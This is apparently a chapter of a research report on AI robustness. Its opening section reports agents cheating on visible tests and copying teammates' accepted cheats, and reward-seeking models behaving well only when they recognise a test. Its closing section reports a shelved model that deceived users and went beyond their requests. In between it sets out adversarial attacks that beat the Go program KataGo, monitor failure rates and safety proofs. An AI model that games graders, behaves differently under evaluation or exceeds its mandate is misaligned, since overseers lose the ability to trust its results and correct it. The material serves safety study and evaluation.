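Agents also cheat more after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing a teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The effect carried over to new problems with no teammates'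 work in view, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen none. The models were not retrained between the two problems, so a low cheating rate for an agent working alone may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a team.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating, but not reliably. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under the anti-cheating prompts, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's own infrastructure.

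A reward-seeker would also do well on a test like Gray Swan's if it recognised the test and expected the grader to punish cheating. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private, which stops models from learning the answers in advance, but they can still notice that they are being tested. The two o3 checkpoints show how a good score could mislead an evaluator. When they believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 9% of the time and the early one 24%. Those figures alone would make the late checkpoint look more trustworthy, although its honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader rewarded.

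There is no evidence that this explains the low rates of the GPT-6.2 models. Better training environments, direct penalties for cheating and greater skill at solving tasks honestly could all have produced them. Contrastive training on synthetic documents could help separate these explanations from reward-seeking, but it requires retraining copies of the model. For closed models, only the developers and those they give access can do that.

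## Trained agents facing adversarial opponents

A test score is an average over the situations in the test, but an opponent can steer an agent into situations the test left out. The board game Go shows how much this matters. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat the program KataGo by two games to one, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Shin had a two-stone handicap, which a Go teacher interviewed by Lantz in *go lives* valued at about 18 points. A few years earlier, a researcher who was a Go expert had exploited a kind of position that KataGo misjudged, winning over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot with no handicap and winning even after giving the bot nine stones.

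Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3% against an odd strategy that one opponent in a million uses. That weakness lowers its average win rate by about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, too little for any ordinary test to detect. But an opponent who knows the strategy can use it in every game and win 97% of them. Further training against ordinary opponents can improve the program's average without changing its 3% win rate against that strategy.

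The reward in these games is a win or loss, so the failures come from the policy, not from a learned reward. They are failures of capability, because the agent still plays to win but misjudges the position. The gap between average and worst case carries over to learned rewards, because training steers a policy toward errors in its reward model, much as an opponent exploits errors in the agent's play. But a lost game exposes the error immediately, while an exploited reward model gives a high score. The games provide no evidence about whether a learned reward matches what its designers want.

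### Robots that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that controlled simulated robots. The games included a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, which here meant playing against older versions of their opponents.

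Most earlier attacks on such agents had tampered with their input, for example by adding noise to camera images. Gleave and colleagues allowed the adversary only to move its own body. It couldn't read the victim's parameters, but it could play against the victim as often as it liked. The victim's policy was frozen, so the adversary could treat it as part of the environment:

next state ~ T(s, a, b), with the victim's action b drawn from π_v(b | s)

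Here s is the state, a is the adversary's action, T is the rules of the simulated world, and π_v is the victim's policy. This leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one agent. The adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victims.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner.

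To find out how the adversary won, the researchers hid its position from the runner by fixing that part of the runner's input at a typical starting value:

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

The runner needed to see a normal blocker in order to get past it. Against the adversary, seeing was what made it fall.

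The attack didn't work everywhere. A sumo wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead of falling. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than normal opponents did. It did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, which gave it fewer joint positions it could use to confuse the victim.

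Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker unless the retraining included one too. After either kind of retraining, the researchers could train a new adversary that won at least as often as the old one had. The new adversaries won by tripping the runner, which suggests that retraining had at least made it harder to confuse.

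### Training against a frozen KataGo

Those robots were not especially skilled, so better agents might have been harder to fool. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest public Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), which first appeared in 2022. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search then explores how the most promising moves might play out. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

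The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, since training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. A normal Go program's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way the program does, whereas the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program and learn little, so training started against an early, weaker version of KataGo, moved on to later versions, and then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

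The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It beat KataGo without search 99.9% of the time, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games. They repeated the attack on the patched program and got a second adversary with an entirely different strategy. It also beat the unpatched version:

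| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 search visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary's win rate against KataGo with 10 million visits was measured over only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, which is too slow for a practical defence.

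These win rates put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability, which is the difference between the best possible win rate against it and the best possible win rate against perfect play. If the players draw colours at random, nobody can win more than half their games against a perfect player. A 97% win rate therefore means an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points at that level of search. Nobody can calculate the exact value, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

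### Why people can copy the attack

A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the second adversary first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. The adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but for most of the game it rates its chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

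KataGo's creator, David Wu, offers an explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group's survival depends on the empty points inside it, and a rule of thumb for judging these points works for ordinary groups but fails for groups that form a ring. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups. People also find the exception unintuitive, but they usually learn it quickly once someone explains it.

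The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs who would lose to KataGo, so no ranking by strength can predict all three results. Self-play can miss such a weakness because a program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter the positions that a worse player would create.

People can copy the attack because it relies on a type of position rather than a memorised sequence or superhuman calculation. The Go expert on the research team learned it from the adversary's game records and then used it without a computer's help. The expert also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs. These wins don't show that a beginner could do the same, since the attacker still has to guide the game into the right kind of position.

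Top players know about the weakness too. Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to play like a fool, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). The report includes no match results.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contained rings, a share they later raised to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a version of KataGo that had received this training and used 4,096 search visits per move.

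Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second, they alternated between training an adversary to beat the program and training the program to beat that adversary, for nine rounds. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbouring patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

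| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
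| Nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table used rings. A person would find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but a program trained on one kind of ring often misjudged another.

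After nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier adversaries in the series but often lost to new ones. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the version from before the nine rounds. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster attack methods would help defenders by letting them train against many more attacks.

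The vision transformer result shows that this weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the new program without having trained against it. The attacker's total training compute was 467% of the defender's, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because the defender had trained for only 563 GPU-days and the attacker's total includes the training it inherited from the original adversary. The extra training took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the defender's total.

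Attacking the main version of KataGo also takes much less compute than training it when the attacker starts from an earlier adversary. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version was an update of the one from May 2023. The update took about 293 GPU-days, while KataGo had trained for about 15,600 GPU-days in between. But this comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because fewer than 1% of KataGo's games during that year started from the special positions.

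### Three ways to define robustness

Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness for Go programs, which they think could apply to other agents too.

A program is human-robust if it doesn't make serious mistakes that an ordinarily skilled person would avoid. In a hypothetical test of this, an all-knowing observer can hand control to such a person at any moment. The program fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. All the defended programs fail, because an amateur could stop these attacks almost every time, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring.

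Training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an adversary that uses no more computation per move than the victim and wins at least a given share of games. Experiments can only set an upper limit on it, because someone may find an attack that needs less. For a 56% win rate against the May 2024 KataGo with 65,536 visits, that limit is 9% of the computing power used to train KataGo. For a 50% win rate, robustness can't exceed 100% of the victim's training compute, since an attacker could train an equally good program from scratch.

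Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program improves against an adversary as it searches for longer. A natural yardstick is how quickly it improves against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. The benefit of more search varies between attacks. Raising the nine-round program's search from 512 to 4,096 visits cut the separately trained adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%, but a sixteenfold increase in the May 2024 program's search cut the larger-ring adversary's win rate only from 75% to 56%.

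Whether a program is robust therefore depends on the definition. The nine-round program could beat the separately trained adversary by searching more, but that adversary took little compute to train and exploited a blunder that people would avoid.

### Whether any defence now holds

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay written after the first attacks, raised two possibilities. KataGo might have one or two faults that extra training could fix, or it might have so many that someone could always train a new adversary to exploit another. The later experiments support the second possibility, at least for the methods tried so far.

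*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this design reduced the estimated probability that a fixed attack would succeed from 70% to 24%. The games didn't test the network against an adversary trained to beat it, which would be harder to resist.

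In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". The size of the ring, the space inside it and the state of the groups around it can combine in too many ways for training to cover them all. No defence in this later work has withstood a newly trained adversary. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego, but did not test either approach on Go.

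### Attack and defence in language models

Larger models might in time close the gap between attack and defence. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied this with language models of many sizes, mostly on classification tasks. Larger models were not consistently harder to attack unless they had safety training. Attackers who used more computing power succeeded steadily more often, even against models with adversarial training. Larger models learned to resist attacks from fewer examples, but each example took more computation to process, so the training used computing power less efficiently overall.

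For every model studied, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did. The trends suggested that larger models with adversarial training might eventually give defenders the advantage, but this is an extrapolation.

A defender can make attacks too expensive even if the cost of an attack grows more slowly than the defender's own spending. Suppose a successful attack initially costs 10% as much as training the defended model, and each doubling of the defender's training budget raises the cost of an attack by half. After ten doublings, the defender spends 1,024 times as much as before, and an attack costs about 58 times as much. The attack's cost has fallen to about 0.6% of the defender's budget, but it may still be more than any likely attacker can afford.

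### Which opponents should count

Withstanding every possible opponent is too strict a requirement for an agent. Perfect play in Go is infeasible, so every practical program will lose to some sequences of moves. Tseng and colleagues also note that no program can be human-robust in every environment. They imagine an almost unbeatable opponent that resigns as soon as it detects a person taking over, so it would lose to any person but beat any computer program.

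A more useful requirement is that no opponent with plausible resources should be able to defeat the agent. Estimates of those resources have to account for copying. The original ring attack took 2,223 GPU-days to train, but that is only about two GPU-days per person if a thousand people share it, and an expert who learned it from game records would need none. The attack also worked against programs it had never trained against, so keeping a model private may not protect it if a similar one is public.

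How much an attacker will spend also depends on the possible gain. Few people would spend thousands of GPU-days to win a game of Go, but defrauding an automated trading system could repay a much larger investment.

Developers can make these attacks harder by restricting access, since the attacks require many games against a frozen copy of the agent. They could limit how often anyone can query an agent, watch for repeated probing, or update the agent while an attacker is still learning. However, Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually freeze a model after validating it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

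Protecting an agent against unlikely opponents can also make it play worse against likely ones. The nine-round Go program lost some of its ordinary strength, and the runner that couldn't see its opponent lost more often to normal blockers. In Lantz's poker example, an unexploitable strategy wins less money from a drunk tourist than one that exploits the tourist's mistakes.

A reward model is under adversarial pressure in every training run because the agent is optimised against it, even if that agent will work alone in a warehouse and may never meet an adversary. The developers set the computing budget for this optimisation, so they at least know how much pressure the reward model has to withstand.

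## Which robustness properties to aim for, and what can be guaranteed

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI laboratory DeepMind divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, in the essay that opened the lab's safety research blog (Vika, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, 2018). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same division. Specification means making a system's behaviour match its designers' intentions, robustness means keeping the system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance means making it easy for its operators to analyse and understand.

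Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017) distinguished specification problems from robustness problems in a set of small grid worlds. Each world has a reward function for the agent and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. A failure is a robustness problem if the two functions match and a specification problem if they differ.

That test is clear-cut because a programmer wrote both functions, but it is less clear when the reward is learned. Suppose a reward model's scores match its designers' judgments on everything the reference policy writes, but the model also gives high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle. This is a specification problem for the policy, which is training on the wrong reward, and a robustness problem for the reward model, which learned from ordinary responses and is extrapolating to strange ones.

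Treating such errors as robustness problems lets developers use tools like adversarial training and new data. These tools can't help when a reward model accurately predicts raters' mistaken judgements, such as a preference for flattery.

### Naming the conditions, the measure and the threshold

Nobody can check a claim that an agent is "robust" until its developers say under which conditions, by what measure and to what standard. A property that people can test has the form

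for every condition c in the set C, Q(c) ≥ t

where Q is the quantity they measure and t is the threshold. The makers of a delivery robot might promise that on any indoor floor, wet or dry, at least 99% of its parcels will arrive undamaged. A competitor could advertise 99.9% by leaving wet floors out of C, so a threshold means little without its set of conditions.

*AI Robustness* (markov, 2022), an entry in an online forum's glossary, defines robustness as an agent's ability to keep both its goal and its capabilities in new environments. The table lists these separately, because an agent can keep one and lose the other, and adds three more properties.

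| Property | Set of conditions | Quantity | Test | Strongest available guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model withstands optimisation | Every policy within a stated divergence of the reference policy | True reward, compared with the reference policy's | People rate samples at several strengths of optimisation | A lower bound on the gain in true reward, if developers know how closely the two rewards correlate on the reference policy's behaviour |
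| The policy keeps its goal | A stated range of situations, including some where likely substitute goals call for different behaviour | Reward for the intended goal | Separate the goals on purpose, as by moving the coin | A limit on the average loss over any mixture of situations, if training has nearly minimised the largest regret and the reward is right |
| The policy stays competent | The same range of situations | Success at whatever goal it pursues | Random samples from the range | A statistical limit on the failure rate for further samples from the same source |
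| The policy withstands attack | Every opponent with a stated budget and level of access | Win rate, or share of tasks completed safely | Train new attackers against a frozen copy | Proofs for restricted kinds of network and narrow specifications; none against open-ended opponents |
| The system fails safely | A wider range, in which some of the earlier assumptions are false | True reward, with a much lower threshold | Break the assumptions on purpose and time the response | A proof for a simple backup controller; none that a monitor will notice every broken assumption |

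All these guarantees depend on facts that developers have to establish separately. The limit on competence is also weaker than the general form requires, because it applies to the average result over a source of situations, not to the result in each one. Nobody can list the conditions a language model will meet in open-ended use, so no guarantee in the table covers its behaviour as a whole.

The entry for safe failure follows the self-driving car example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The car meets a full set of requirements in listed scenarios and a smaller core set outside them. While it drives, monitors check whether the assumptions behind the full set still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. The backup also needs a specified set of conditions under which it must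 work. These might include any weather, but not a bridge collapsing under the car, which no backup could handle.

### When the agent's abilities change

These conditions describe the agent's surroundings, but the agent also changes when developers train more capable versions. In February 2018 the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed that a plan for safe AI should be robust to scale, meaning that it should keep working, or at least fail gently, if the system turns out more capable than expected, less capable, or uneven in its abilities.

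A plan is robust to scaling up if it doesn't rely on the agent being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant's check is to imagine that the agent actually maximises whatever it is optimising for. Blocking an agent's shortcuts one at a time fails this check, because it works only until the agent finds a shortcut the developers haven't thought of. Marklund and colleagues' catastrophe theorem describes the same danger.

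A plan is not robust to scaling down if it needs the agent to be very good at something. One of Garrabrant's examples is a system that predicts people's judgements and takes only the actions it predicts they would approve. The system might be safe if its predictions were perfect, but errors accumulate when predictions build on each other. If ten such predictions are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

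Relative scale matters when one part of a system checks another. Suppose one program proposes plans and a second program checks them, missing one flawed plan in 1,000. A single flawed plan has a 0.1% chance of passing. But a proposer capable enough to try 5,000 flawed plans against a copy of the checker has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that would pass.

One reader of Garrabrant's proposal saw little reason to worry about scaling down if tests show that a component is far more capable than the plan requires. That is a fair reply for measurable skills, such as checking arithmetic, but it is hard to measure how well a system predicts human approval of actions that nobody has considered.

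The same reader thought developers would often have good evidence about relative scale. For example, one more training update makes a model only slightly better, so the older version should be able to check the newer one. Another reader answered that hiding flaws and finding them may need different skills, so a model could improve faster at hiding them, even if the same network does both.

Someone else pointed out that in complex systems, properties that seem independent of scale usually hold only over some orders of magnitude. A team could allow for this by including a range of capabilities in C and repeating its tests when a new model falls outside that range. Garrabrant accepted that developers may have to rely on plans that aren't robust to scale. In that case, they should know this and avoid pushing those systems too far.

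In 2022 Adam Shimi applied the idea of scaling down to the safety plan itself. Some researchers argue that tools revealing everything a model was thinking would solve the alignment problem, because people could catch every bad plan before the model acted on it. Shimi replied that the tools would have to be nearly perfect, because the plans that merely very good tools miss may be the dangerous ones.

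### Where to put the threshold

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually compare an agent with the best possible policy. This shows how much better the agent could have done, but not whether it did any harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund et al.) proposes two other points of comparison.

The baseline value is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. A lower value means that the agent has made things worse, but a robot that knocks over a vase does that too, so a definition of catastrophe needs a scale. Marklund and colleagues put the baseline value at one end of the scale and the orthogonal value at the other. The orthogonal value is the expected true return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, this course of events is independent of the true reward and comes from the distribution with the shortest description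 as a computer program.

Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

With η = 0.5, a catastrophe is anything that wipes out at least half of the difference between the two values.

In the building game Minecraft, for example, losing the whole difference would be a disaster. Suppose a player has spent years building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. A very short program could fill every cell with air or with random blocks, leaving no parks or houses. Either result would also be very unlikely to contain what this player hates most, a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. A malicious agent might build that city, so the worst possible value is far lower than the orthogonal value.

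Measuring against the worst case can therefore make a disaster look mild. Suppose the best possible value is 20, the baseline is 15, the orthogonal value is 0, and a malicious agent would bring about −100. An agent that achieves 3 loses only 14% of the range from best to worst, but destroys 80% of the value people had before it arrived.

Marklund and colleagues also calculate both values for a small grid world in which one unknown square is the best place to be and another is the worst. People have already brought the state of the world close to the best square, and they will keep moving it closer if nobody deploys an agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from later human progress. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that froze this world in its starting position would score 4.1. It would destroy nothing that already exists, but by this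 definition it would be almost halfway to a full catastrophe because it would prevent all further progress.

V is an average over everything the designers are unsure of, so a design can have a high V despite a small chance of disaster. On the earlier scale, a design that leads to 18 nine times in ten and to 0 otherwise averages 16.2, which is above the baseline. Ranking it above the baseline is correct in theory, because the values are supposed to reflect how designers feel about gambles. But nobody knows these values that precisely, so a cautious team would also limit the probability of the worst outcomes.

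Nobody can calculate the orthogonal value of the real world either, so the definition is more useful for theorems than for release decisions. Companies use cruder thresholds. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI counts an event as a systemic risk if a single incident could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. An outsider can check such numbers, but they leave out harm that accumulates over many small incidents. OpenAI also doesn't have one fixed definition, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

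Different properties need different thresholds. For competence, a reasonable measure is the distance from the best possible result. For a reward model under optimisation, the baseline value is a safer threshold than the reference policy's reward, because a bad reference policy may itself do harm. Safe failure needs a threshold for catastrophe, because a system that is failing has already stopped working properly.

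### How much a clean test shows

Suppose an agent goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million uses |
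|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If an agent has no failures in 3,000 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%, or a thousand failures in a million uses. That rate may be acceptable if each failure delays a parcel, but not if each one deletes a database. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

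If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about three times per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the failure rate of such a car is probably below one in a million miles. This is too generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure.

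The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a team writes 30 scenarios and makes 100 small variations of each. If the agent handles all variations of a scenario in the same way, the team has effectively run 30 trials, and the highest failure rate compatible with the results is 9.5%.

The limit also may not hold if conditions change after the test. An agent might always fail in a situation that makes up one in 100,000 cases at the time of testing. A test of 3,000 cases would have a 97% chance of missing the problem. If the situation later became a thousand times more common, the agent would fail in 1% of its uses, ten times the limit the test seemed to establish. As an example of such a change, Dalrymple and colleagues describe human drivers who grow used to self-driving cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

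Deliberately searching for failures finds more of them than random sampling does, but a search that finds nothing doesn't show how often the agent fails. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Tests of a reward-seeking model can also mislead, because it may behave well only when it recognises a test.

Developers can also combine safeguards. If two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.01%. If the second monitor also misses half of the actions that the first one misses, both will miss 0.5%, fifty times as many. Two monitors based on similar language models are likely to share many mistakes, so a team would have to measure the overlap before relying on the smaller number.

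### What a proof requires

Engineers of aircraft and bridges rely on theory as well as tests. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood structures better, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. They want something similar for AI, and call their approach guaranteed safe AI. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a numerical bound.

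A delivery robot shows how the parts fit together. In the world model, people walk at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. The robot in the model never exceeds 1 metre per second, and it takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. The specification is that the robot never touches a person while it is moving.

From full speed, the robot needs 0.7 seconds to stop and travels 0.45 metres in that time. A person can walk at most 1.4 metres in 0.7 seconds. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 1.85 metres, it will have stopped before any contact. This proof holds whichever direction people walk, so it doesn't require predicting where they will go. It also holds for any steering policy that can't override the brake, even a neural network that nobody understands.

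The guarantee fails if its assumptions are wrong, for example if someone rides a bicycle through the corridor, the floor is wet, or the sensors miss a child. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a proof covers n steps, and the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the specification holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, that minimum is 99% for 100 steps but 37% for 10,000. This is one reason to verify a system for a limited period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

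They rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide. The table gives some of the levels on each scale:

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Assumptions left implicit in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully checked | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | A pool of human judges, or written rules that an AI system interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties | A complete account of what people want in every context |
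| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches that also examine the system's internal states | A sound limit on the probability of failure |

Human feedback and rubrics applied by AI judges resemble the weak versions of a specification. Developers could in principle prove that a policy earns a high learned reward, but the proof would not guarantee a high true reward if the learned reward is wrong. Learning a reward from feedback has familiar obstacles, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that the resulting reward model is also usually hard to interpret.

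A system can also satisfy a safety specification completely, unlike most rewards. If the robot never touches anyone while moving, it has nothing further to gain. Dalrymple and colleagues require this property because it relieves the pressure to optimise. An agent that maximises an open-ended reward always benefits from finding another error in that reward.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model for guaranteed safe AI. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. Second, if an AI system is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, its existence would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every argument for a system's safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

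The last reply is right, but explicit assumptions can still be false. The argument from dangerous AI is less convincing, because a model good enough for an AI system to plan with may be far too complicated for people to check. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that models of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity. They suggest allowing for every behaviour in a broad set, as was done with the robot, instead of predicting a single one.

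Specifications are even harder to write for general-purpose systems. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to safety also require specifying what the system should do, and that a whole system may be easier to specify than its parts. For example, nobody can write down exactly what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anyone" is comparatively clear.

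Some narrow specifications are already within reach, in their view, such as a machine that makes DNA but provably can't make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Even these guarantees can fail, since people have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

The remaining objection, that proofs take too much expert labour, has become much weaker. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI systems would take over most of this work, and such systems can now write research-level proofs that a computer checks. The verifier therefore takes much less expert labour. But these proofs don't establish whether a world model is true or whether a specification captures what people want, so these two parts now limit what developers can guarantee.

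### Properties that work against each other

A team that improves one property can make its agent more dangerous if it neglects another. Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar situation acts competently with probability c, and otherwise does nothing useful or harmful. When it acts competently, it pursues the wrong goal with probability g. If the right goal brings a benefit b and the wrong one does harm h, the average result is

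c × [(1 − g) × b − g × h]

More competence improves this result only if g is less than b/(b + h). Suppose the benefit is 1, the harm is 5 and the agent has the wrong goal a quarter of the time. The expression in square brackets is then −0.5, so doubling c from 0.4 to 0.8 changes the average result from −0.2 to −0.4. If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, more competence helps only if the agent has the wrong goal less than 1% of the time.

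This supports Mikulik's preference for confusion over competent pursuit of the wrong goal, but only where confusion is harmless. A confused car can't safely stop on a motorway, so its developers need both competence and the right goal, or a backup system competent enough to pull over.

Safe failure can conflict with usefulness and with resistance to attack. In a crowded corridor, someone is nearly always within 1.85 metres of the delivery robot, so the brake rule that makes it safe also stops it from delivering anything. Anyone could disrupt the service just by standing beside the robot. Similarly, if a language model hands unusual requests to a person, an attacker could overwhelm the staff by sending thousands of such requests.

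Developers can reduce these conflicts by changing the set of conditions. If the robot moves at half its speed, for example, it stops in 0.45 seconds and can safely let people come within about 1.06 metres. The brake rule then interferes less often, but deliveries are slower.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved in tests. The company had planned to release the model in October, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that it was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had broken the story.

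*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and calls the two tendencies a potentially dangerous combination. In the formula above, this corresponds to a capable agent with too high a value of g.

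OpenAI had applied a different kind of standard to an earlier model that month. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Crossing a capability threshold meant that OpenAI had to add stronger safeguards before release, whereas poor results on alignment tests stopped GPT-6.1 from being released at all.

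Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it, because a reward-seeking model has a reason to behave well in tests but no obvious reason to deceive people only during them. OpenAI therefore had good grounds for its decision.

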